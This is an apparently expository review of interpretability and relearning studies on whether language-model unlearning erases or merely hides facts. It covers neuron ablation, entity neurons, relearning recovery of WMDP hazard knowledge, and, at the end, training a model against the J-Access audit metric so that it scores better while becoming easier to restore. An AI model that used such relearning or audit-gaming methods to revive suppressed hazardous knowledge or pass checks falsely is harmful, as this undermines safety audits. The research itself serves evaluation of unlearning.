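In all these studies, researchers have to infer what a model stores. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two-layer networks small enough to read directly.

Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and must detect whether they satisfy any of several clauses. One clause might require variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. After training, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of one clause and push the output towards "yes". Others lower the output to prevent false alarms when variables from different clauses are true together. Each clause represents a fact, and the researchers can see from the weights whether the network still encodes it.

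They made the networks forget a clause using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Distillation trains a fresh network to imitate the original on data without the clause, so its result is the closest of the three to a retain-only model. They tuned each method until the network never detected the clause but still detected the other clauses.

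They then trained the networks for up to 60 more steps on different data and recorded when detection of the forgotten clause reached 80%. The table covers clauses that share no variables.

| Method | Distance from original weights | Median steps, forgotten clause only | Median steps, all clauses | Median steps, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% failed) |
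| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | All failed | All failed |

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so 0 means that the weights for the clause point in the same direction as before unlearning. After unlearning with gradient ascent or task vectors, the networks failed to detect the clause, although its weights were almost unchanged. The knowledge was suppressed rather than erased, and it often came back after further training, even on data that didn't include the clause.

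The distilled networks are a useful control. They relearned the clause in 17 steps when trained on nothing else, which is only about two and a half times as long as after gradient ascent. Quick recovery on the forgotten data is therefore weak evidence that anything was left over. Recovery from other clauses was much more informative, since the distilled networks never managed it. (Their large weight distance is less informative, because neurons in a fresh network have no reason to line up with the original's.)

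Kodama and colleagues also measured, for each neuron and clause, what share of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the line between the erased and original weights. For networks erased with task vectors, the average share was at least 0.91 in every setting. Random movement would average about 0.42 in four dimensions and less in higher dimensions. The measure doesn't distinguish movement towards the original weights from movement away from them, but movement towards them is much more likely because detection returned. Recovery therefore seems to undo the erasure rather than build a new way of detecting the clause.

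Neurons that support detection and neurons that prevent false alarms moved by about the same amount. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a separate group of suppressors hides intact knowledge. In these networks, small changes spread over both kinds of neuron were enough to hide a clause.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models, which have many more layers and usually encode several concepts in one neuron. But it shows that a model can completely lose a behaviour while its weights stay nearly unchanged, as the ConceptVectors results suggest.

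### Where the studies agree

All five studies suggest that ordinary fine-tuning methods leave much of the original machinery in place. They use different models and kinds of evidence, so a flaw in one technique is less likely to explain the pattern. The exceptions are methods designed to work differently, such as distillation into a fresh network or edits to particular weights.

The studies agree much less on what hides the knowledge. Hong and colleagues' restoration experiments suggest that MLP neurons in the last few layers hide it, while Yang and colleagues' attribution scores suggest that attention does. Both could be right if changes in attention alter the input to the late neurons. Kodama and colleagues' small networks had no separate group of suppressors.

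Some of the evidence that knowledge remains is causal, because damaging concept neurons and removing directions from attention heads both changed the models' answers. The comparisons of weights and attribution scores are correlational, as is the link between suppressor neurons and recovery after retraining. None of the four language-model studies switched off only the suspected suppressors in an unlearned model to see whether the answer came back. The restoration experiments came closest, but they reset every MLP neuron in the chosen layers, so they changed the neurons that carry the knowledge along with those that suppress it.

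## Does ablating a neuron show where a fact is stored?

When Hong and colleagues damaged the neurons in their ConceptVectors benchmark, the models' answers about the matching concepts got much worse. It is tempting to conclude that those neurons stored the knowledge. What an ablation shows is weaker, namely that the answer depended on the neuron in that model and on those prompts. To get from there to storage, an auditor has to assume three more things:

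- The answer changed because the neuron's contribution was missing, not because the replacement value disrupted the model.
- The contribution was specific to this fact, not something the neuron does for many facts.
- The neuron supplied the fact itself, and didn't just control whether a fact from elsewhere reached the output.

Auditors may also take an unchanged answer after ablation as a sign that the neuron doesn't hold the fact. This assumes that nothing else in the model can perform the neuron's function. Any of these assumptions can fail.

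### Influence without storage

Suppose a neuron activates at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to signal that a city should come next, and an attention head uses this signal to retrieve "Paris" from the tower's name. Zeroing the neuron would make "Paris" much less likely, although its weights contain no information about the Eiffel Tower. It would also make "Rome" less likely for the Colosseum. The neuron influences the answer, but a model that had never learned where the tower is could contain the same neuron.

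In *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), Balogh argues that "knowledge neurons" work in roughly this way in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. Zeroing these neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, when it should have lowered it if the neurons stored the facts. The probability rose on 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, hardly changed on two and fell on one.

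The lists for different prompts also overlapped heavily. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, even though the prompts had unrelated answers, such as Berlin and Jupiter. Balogh found that these neurons push the output towards very common words such as "the" and "in", and concludes that attention had already brought the answer into the residual stream. On this view, the attribution method finds neurons that influence the output but don't store the fact.

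The rise is unexpected, because removing neurons with high positive scores should lower the probability. The ranking may have used the absolute value of the scores, which would include neurons that suppress the answer. Or the neurons' effects may interact when all of them are removed at once. In either case, a high attribution rank doesn't show that a neuron stores the fact.

Balogh's result covers only the last layer of one small model, which is an unlikely place to find facts. In the Beats Music example, attention has usually retrieved the company's owner by that layer. Balogh accepts that MLPs in middle layers promote the right attributes. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts, because BERT processes text in both directions and information flows through it differently. Zeroing the BERT neurons did lower the right answer's probability.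 The two studies are compatible, but they show that similar methods can select neurons with opposite effects.

Copying activations is a better test of storage than removing them. Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's, to see whether the model would then answer with the first capital. It didn't in any of five attempts, and the first capital's probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh acknowledges that five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

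An auditor working with TOFU could copy a neuron's weights from the original model into the retain-only model. If the retain-only model then gave an answer that it couldn't have guessed, those weights must have contained the missing information. If it didn't, the test would be inconclusive, because the fact might depend on many neurons.

### Facts and word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same attribution method to grammar, looking for neurons behind the choice between words like "this" and "these" before a noun. In BERT, the method found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun that they tried. Zeroing that neuron made words such as "several" and "both" less likely, and most singular words more likely.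 By their measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word (one can write "scattered rioting") but usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together. They say the neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

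The ablations reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer only 2% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. So a neuron can clearly affect probabilities while the rest of the model still determines the answer. But this doesn't show that the information is entirely elsewhere, because the effect would also be small if the information were spread across many neurons and the method had found only a few of them.

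Niu and colleagues also tested whether edited facts behave like knowledge. They used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but when a sentence began with Ottawa, it still described Ottawa as Canada's capital. After another edit, the model's output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

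Whether such patterns count as knowledge matters less for unlearning than for philosophy, because if a word pattern makes a model print someone's phone number, the number has leaked. An ablation result may hold only for the wordings tested, so an auditor who has found neurons behind "The capital of Canada is" should also test the reversed question and versions with synonyms.

### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

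If researchers could find where a model stores a fact, one would expect that to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which reverses the logic of ablation by breaking the model's answer and then looking for a state that repairs it:

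1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model loses the answer. In one example about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP states in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

A large recovery suggests that the restored layers carry information about the fact. Many facts appeared to be outside layers 4 to 9, the layers where editors like ROME and MEMIT work well.

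Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at several layers and found that the edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. They reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zeroing hidden states, which is closer to ablation.

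The ROME result partly reflects a ceiling effect. On average, its edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The other experiments left more. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including making the true answer less likely, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

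These experiments tested whole layers, not single neurons, but the reasoning applies to both. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a successful intervention at one point in the network doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there. This fits the results of Patil and colleagues, who could often still recover the old answer with the logit lens after a successful ROME edit.

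### How a backup neuron hides a carrier

An unchanged answer can also mislead, because other neurons may be able to do the same job. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for "degenerate knowledge neurons", borrowing a biological term for different parts that can perform the same function. These are groups of neurons where zeroing only some barely lowers the right answer's probability, but zeroing all of them lowers it a lot. Checking every subset of n neurons would take about 2ⁿ runs, so they searched only pairs. They found such pairs in BERT, GPT-2, and multilingual versions of BERT and GPT.

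This definition covers two different situations. In one, both neurons always contribute, like the two carriers in the earlier example, and neither takes over from the other. If each contributes enough by itself, ablating one barely changes the softmax probability, but the logit difference would reveal both contributions.

In the other situation, one neuron is a true backup that becomes active only when the other fails. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Suppose a carrier in layer 10 adds 4 to the right answer's logit. A backup in layer 20 adds 3.5 if the answer is missing from the residual stream, but nothing if it is already prominent there. With a rival answer at a logit of 1, and ignoring normalisation, the results are as follows.

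| Neuron ablated | Final logit | Final probability | Logit lens at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Carrier | 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Backup | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

An auditor who ablated one neuron at a time and looked at the output would conclude that neither the carrier nor the backup matters much. Measuring the logit difference doesn't help, because it falls by only 0.5 when the carrier is missing. The search by Chen and colleagues would probably miss this pair too, because it starts from neurons with high attribution scores, and a backup that is inactive in a normal run scores about zero.

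The lens reading at layer 15 does reveal the carrier, because the backup acts after that point. Alternatively, the auditor can ablate the carrier while holding all later neurons at their original activations. The backup then stays inactive, and the final probability falls to 0.27. This measures what the carrier normally contributes, whereas ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without it. Both measurements matter for unlearning, because a developer who erased only the carrier would remove a real copy of the fact, but the model would still give the right answer 92% of the time.

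Some repair can happen without a backup neuron. If ablation removes a large vector from the residual stream, the final normalisation scales up what remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

Redundancy seems to be common in real models, as Hochman and colleagues' alternative sets of layers suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So if ablating four or five neurons leaves an answer intact, the auditor has learned little about whether those neurons carry it.

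### Separating a missing fact from a damaged model

A large ablation effect may come from the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Zeroing is especially risky for neurons that are almost always active. Three of the eight neurons that recurred in Balogh's lists fire on 79% to 88% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text.

Mean ablation would keep the neurons' constant contribution and remove only what varies from prompt to prompt. The disappearance of the 8-point rise under mean ablation would strengthen Balogh's case that the neurons contain nothing about particular facts. If the rise persisted, the neurons would have to be responding to something in those prompts.

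A stricter control replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a prompt that has the same wording but a different subject. For the Eiffel Tower, the auditor could use the activation on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the neuron only signals that a city should come next, its activation is about the same on both prompts, so the swap changes little, whereas zeroing the neuron could make the answer wrong. If the swap lowers the probability of "Paris", the neuron's activation must depend in some way on which landmark the prompt names.

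Passing this ablation test doesn't show that a neuron stores a fact, because a neuron that merely recognises the Eiffel Tower would also pass. A neuron near the output could also supply the right word without any link to the subject. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" for questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating it could damage both answers. An auditor who checked for side effects only on questions about other Gospels or other software would see none, and might decide the neuron was specific to one fact.

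Control questions have to vary one part of the fact at a time. If ablating a neuron makes "Paris" less likely as the location of the Eiffel Tower, checking which other answers also become less likely can show what the neuron does.

| What the neuron might do | Other answers that should also suffer |
|---|---|
| Register that the answer is a city | The cities of other landmarks |
| Recognise the Eiffel Tower | The tower's height and the year it opened |
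| Promote the word "Paris" | The capital of France |
| Link the Eiffel Tower to Paris | Only other wordings of the same question |

Only the last pattern supports the claim that the neuron stores the fact, and even then the link might depend on earlier neurons that the auditor hasn't found. Real neurons may also fit more than one row. Chen and colleagues point out that a neuron that isn't needed for one fact may be essential for another, so an ablation that leaves the audited answer unchanged can still make other answers worse.

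### Neurons that identify a person or place

Perhaps the best evidence that single neurons can control access to facts comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched for neurons that respond to one particular person, place or thing, which they call entity cells. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised the activations against 399 general prompts, so that z measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron, and scored each neuron by

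(mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and about equally to every prompt about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

Yona and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by multiplying their activations by numbers as low as −3. For Barack Obama's neuron, this cut recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that uses the model's answers about unknown names as a baseline. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind, which included checks that the model hadn't broken down.

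There are two reasons to be cautious about this part of the evidence. Multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and also adds three times its opposite, which is probably further from normal operation than zero would be. The comparison with Trump is also weaker than it looks, because Obama's neuron presumably hardly fires on prompts about Trump, so multiplying its activation by −3 would change very little. Reversing a different neuron that is equally active on prompts about Obama would be a better control for damage.

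Their other experiment is more convincing because it makes the model give right answers, which damaging the model is unlikely to do. They replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set X's hidden state to an average of the hidden states for many entities. They then set one entity's neuron to a value based on that neuron's activation when the name is present. The table shows how often the first token of a right answer was among the model's top five predictions, for 109 questions the model could answer with the real name.

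| State at "X" | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity | 1.8% |
| Average entity, with the right entity's neuron set | 63.3% |
| Average entity, with another entity's neuron set | 1.8% |

Yona and colleagues note that the 63.3% is somewhat optimistic because they chose the intervention strength separately for each entity. Even so, the difference from the controls is far too large to be due to chance.

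But the neuron for Obama doesn't store his spouse's name. It sits in layer 2 and affects many kinds of facts about him, so it probably identifies him to later layers, which then retrieve those facts. Yona and colleagues therefore describe these neurons as access points. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, as did different forms of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages, which suggests that the neurons respond to the entity and not just to a string of letters. Not all the neurons are exclusive to one entity, since the search picked the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same one for Troy and Helen of Troy.

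Suppressing one early neuron can stop a model from recalling anything about a person, even though every fact about that person remains in later layers. Unlearning could have the same effect if it only stopped the name from activating that neuron. An auditor could check for this by finding the neuron in the original model, restoring its usual activation in the unlearned model, and seeing whether the answers return.

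That check won't always be available. The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues tested, and all the entities were popular. TOFU's fictitious authors appear only in fine-tuning data, so they may not have dedicated neurons.

### The 2026 debate about single neurons

Many researchers had come to see single neurons as poor units of study because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has more concepts than neurons, unrelated concepts share neurons. If this were usual, ablating almost any neuron would also disturb random other knowledge.

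In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because the two add opposite vectors to the residual stream. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. A neuron's apparently unrelated jobs had often developed from each other during training. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

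Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen for weak activations. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

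In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many MLP blocks for each token. Most neurons in those blocks had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the blocks' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The damage from zeroing a neuron should therefore depend heavily on how active it is, which is another reason to match control neurons by activation instead of choosing them at random.

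That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An auditor of a large model may therefore have to search many more active neurons for each answer, even if each neuron's role is clear.

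In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that the many neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it, and concluded that facts are distributed but still readable.

If each neuron has one clear role, ablations become easier to plan and check. An auditor can read what a neuron adds, predict which other answers should get worse without it, and treat unexpected side effects as a sign of damage. But a neuron with one role doesn't necessarily hold one fact. For a neuron that adds "John", the knowledge of who wrote the Gospel must depend at least partly on whatever activates the neuron for that question. Neurons with clear roles can also be redundant, so an auditor may have to ablate a large group of related neurons before the answer changes.

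Most of this evidence comes from models that haven't undergone unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined models after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

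## Do internal traces predict that a fact will come back?

If a lens reading or an ablation has detected a forgotten fact, that fact should be easier to bring back than one the model never knew. Relearning tests this by briefly training the unlearned model further, without examining its hidden states or neurons.

### Held-out facts and a control model

Retraining a model on a forgotten fact and then testing it on that fact proves little about whether the model still held it, because any working model can learn the fact. The usual solution, which Yang and colleagues also used, is to split the forgotten facts into two groups, retrain on one and test on the other. If nobody could guess the second group's answers from the first, any that return must have come from the model's weights.

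However, training a model on one group of facts often helps it guess the other. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers to them. Perhaps it had learned what a right answer in TOFU tends to look like.

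The remedy is to put a retain-only model through the same retraining. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.2 1B, retraining only on TOFU's retain set. The table shows extraction strength, roughly how much of an answer's ending a model can reproduce when given the beginning.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.064 | 0.063 |
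| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 |

The retain-only model hardly changed, so the other models were recovering old answers rather than learning new ones. The retain-only model had already trained on TOFU's questions about other authors, which may be why it didn't improve while Phi-1.5 did.

The amount recovered also depends on the scoring method. On questions about dangerous biology, Feng and colleagues found that retrained models came close to their original accuracy when scored by the letter of the chosen option, but recovered less, especially after NPO, when scored by the text of the answer.

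### Deeb and Roger's 88%

The best-known result of this kind comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They wanted facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and Pac-Man came out. They also used general-knowledge questions and a version of the WMDP hazard questions with near-duplicates removed. For each dataset they made Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 questions, retrained it on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. Their main measure was

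recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning didn't reduce recovery much. On the historical dates, retraining still restored most of the answers after RMU had cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

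The recovery rate counts some lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model got 80% of four-option questions right, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both accuracies lowers the recovery rate to about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger give a precise meaning to the claim that this information was still in the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. Unlearning has removed the answer if

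I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In their example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the original model had learned that, the weights after complete unlearning should not be predictably different. High accuracy on held-out questions shows that the weights do still depend on the answers. It doesn't show which weights, or whether the unlearned model was using them before the retraining.

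Low accuracy after retraining is harder to interpret, because retraining can undo a general habit of withholding answers but might fail if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to make it hide some of them. The model still had to answer questions about other people's birth years, so it couldn't refuse them all. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought the rest back to 83%. The test therefore worked on one fairly selective, though artificial, way of hiding facts.

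In the main experiments with random birth years, which the model had also learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong-answer training, but still high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so the first two methods may have removed almost all of the information. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset, which accidentally listed a few names more than once with different birth years. Fixing the duplicates reversed the result, so the test is sensitive to small flaws in the data. This is a reason to be careful with TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning.

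The 88% figure applies to methods available in 2024. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that after a newer method, retraining on part of the forget set recovered little of the rest. Recovery also depends on how long the retraining lasts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) analyzes a simplified linear model and considers the change that unlearning makes along one direction of the hidden states. It proves that the number of steps needed to reverse a fixed share of this change is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² measures how much the states vary along that direction. A direction with a tenth of the variance therefore takes ten times as many steps, so a short test could miss information that an attacker would recover by training for longer.

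### What J-Access counts

In August 2026, Song and colleagues used relearning to test whether an internal reading can predict recovery. Their score, J-Access, measures how often the Jacobian lens ranks a word linked to a forgotten author in its top ten when the model is given a TOFU question about that author. They rescale the score so that 0 matches the retain-only model and 1 matches the original. They leave out questions that the unlearned model answers openly, because an answer about to appear in the output will normally appear in the late layers too.

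Of 398 publicly available models unlearned with eight methods, 85% had more access to the forgotten authors than the retain-only model did. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had covered less than a third of the distance from the original to the retain-only model. Models with similar results on behavioural tests often had very different scores, even when they had been unlearned with the same method.

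But the median depends on which models people have published. A collection like this includes many settings of each method, some too weak to be useful, so 0.69 doesn't estimate what a careful developer would achieve.

### Predictions about whole models

Song and colleagues then retrained models on a few of the forgotten authors and measured how much information about other forgotten authors came back. The table shows rank correlations between J-Access before retraining and the results afterwards.

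| What J-Access was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Amount recovered, all retrained models | +0.35 |
| Amount recovered, adjusted for behavioural forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Amount recovered, among models unlearned with the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with a longer list of words counted as hits | +0.71 |
| Training steps needed for recovery | −0.70 |
| Amount recovered, only models that passed the behavioural test | +0.18 |

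Models with higher J-Access scores recovered more, and in fewer steps. The correlation also held among models unlearned with the same method, which shows that J-Access doesn't simply identify the weaker methods.

The last row matters most for an audit. A model passed the behavioural test if TOFU's statistical comparison with the retain-only model gave a p-value above 0.01. Auditors can reject the other models without examining their internals, so J-Access is most needed for the models that passed. Among those, its correlation with recovery was only 0.18. The squared correlations suggest that J-Access accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in rank across all retrained models and 3% among those that passed. Correlations normally weaken somewhat when a group contains a narrower range of models, but a low J-Access score is still only slight reassurance about a model that has passed its output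 tests.

Other internal measures predict recovery to some extent. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that models tend to recover quickly when their internal features keep most of their structure, and with difficulty or not at all when that structure changes a lot. Chen and colleagues measured whether unlearning had mainly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Across 30 models that still worked properly, this measure correlated with recovery at −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. But it mostly separates methods that remove selected weights from methods that change all weights slightly, and it ranks the second group only coarsely.

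In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how sensitive a model's loss on forget-set text is to changes in its weights, and how much unlearning altered that sensitivity. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those with larger alterations tended to regain more accuracy on WMDP (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because unlearning had barely changed three of the models, so they had no lost accuracy to recover.

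Three other models, including the ones unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, recovered about one percentage point at most, compared with 27 after RMU. These three had collapsed, and their general abilities were badly damaged too, but relearning alone would make them look like the most thorough cases of erasure. Failure to relearn is evidence of erasure only if the model can still do other things.

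### Predictions about single facts

Someone who has asked for their phone number to be deleted wants to know whether that particular number will come back, not how often facts come back on average. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether internal readings predicted which of the facts that each model still did not output before retraining would return. The table gives each predictor's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

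| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer before retraining | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership inference attacks | 0.579 |
| J-Access, longer list of words | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
| J-Access, as preregistered | 0.504 |

The preregistered version, which specified whether a higher score should count as a sign of recovery, predicted recovery almost exactly at chance. The plain logit lens did slightly better, but neither lens did as well as the model's output probability. Adding J-Access to the behavioural predictors improved the AUC by 0.0002.

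Song and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why J-Access is informative about a model but not about its individual facts. They suggest, based on experiments in which Hong and colleagues restored parts of the original model, that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share but leaves the facts themselves in place. If so, J-Access reflects how far unlearning has displaced the pathway. Retraining on a few authors would reopen it, and the details of that retraining would determine which other facts come back.

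Measurement noise could produce the same pattern. Suppose random noise adds ten times as much variance to a single reading as real differences between facts do. The reading would then give very little information about any one fact. Averaging over 400 questions would reduce the noise variance to 0.025 times the variance from real differences (10/400), so a comparison between whole models could still work.

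Retraining the same unlearned model several times, each time on different authors, could separate the two explanations. If a different set of facts returned each time, that would mean the retraining determines which facts return, as in the shared-pathway account. If the same facts kept returning, their return must depend on something that was present before the retraining and that the lens failed to measure.

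### Evidence for a shared pathway

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how facts can disappear and return together, although in ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. They trained a model on fictitious biographies, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and later declined slowly.

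To explain this, they used a small network in which the input for each fact is

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction common to all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Learning new facts with similar kinds of answers pushes the hidden states of all old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The new answers then outrank the old ones, but the differences between the old facts' hidden states remain. In a small transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

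The same intervention would be a direct test in unlearned models. A researcher could estimate the common shift using some of the forgotten authors, subtract it, and see whether facts about all the others return together. The steering experiment by Xiang and colleagues was close to this test and brought back many of the lost answers.

Any shared pathway may depend more on how a question is worded than on whom it is about. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether retraining could bring back their full names. Retraining on questions that asked for other authors' full names did so more reliably than retraining on different questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on those different questions recovered none of the names, even though the questions and answers contained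 them. Similar wording may reactivate a common way of answering, in which case recovery would also look different depending on which questions the auditor uses for retraining.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) suggests, however, that individual facts also leave traces of their own. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, partly overwrote them by training on about 3,000 new ones, and then retrained the model on each old fact separately. The model relearned these facts faster than it learned facts whose names and answers it had seen equally often but never paired. Relearning took about 18% fewer training updates than learning completely new facts. The forgetting was only partial and again came from ordinary fine-tuning. J-Access might be too crude to measure these fact-specific traces.

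Predictions might also improve if the auditor knew what the retraining data would be. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tests this on knowledge-graph embeddings, much simpler models that represent people, places and the relations between them as vectors. Even in these models, a first-order estimate of a known update's effect had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with how far each of 1,000 forgotten facts recovered. More elaborate estimates ranked the facts better.

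### When the measure becomes the target

If a high J-Access score goes with more recovery, a developer might reasonably try to train the score down. Song and colleagues tried this at two strengths, with three runs per setting. The table compares the results with two groups of models unlearned by ordinary gradient difference. One group had deep erasure and the other shallow, as measured by the Unlearning Depth Score, which is based on activation patching.

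| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against J-Access | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Weaker training against it | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Stronger training against it | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |

The training lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, which improved the models' audit results, but the models also became somewhat easier to restore, with recovery rising from 0.283 to 0.387. The depth score hardly changed. In the gradient difference models, which had not been trained against J-Access, a low J-Access score did go with little recovery.

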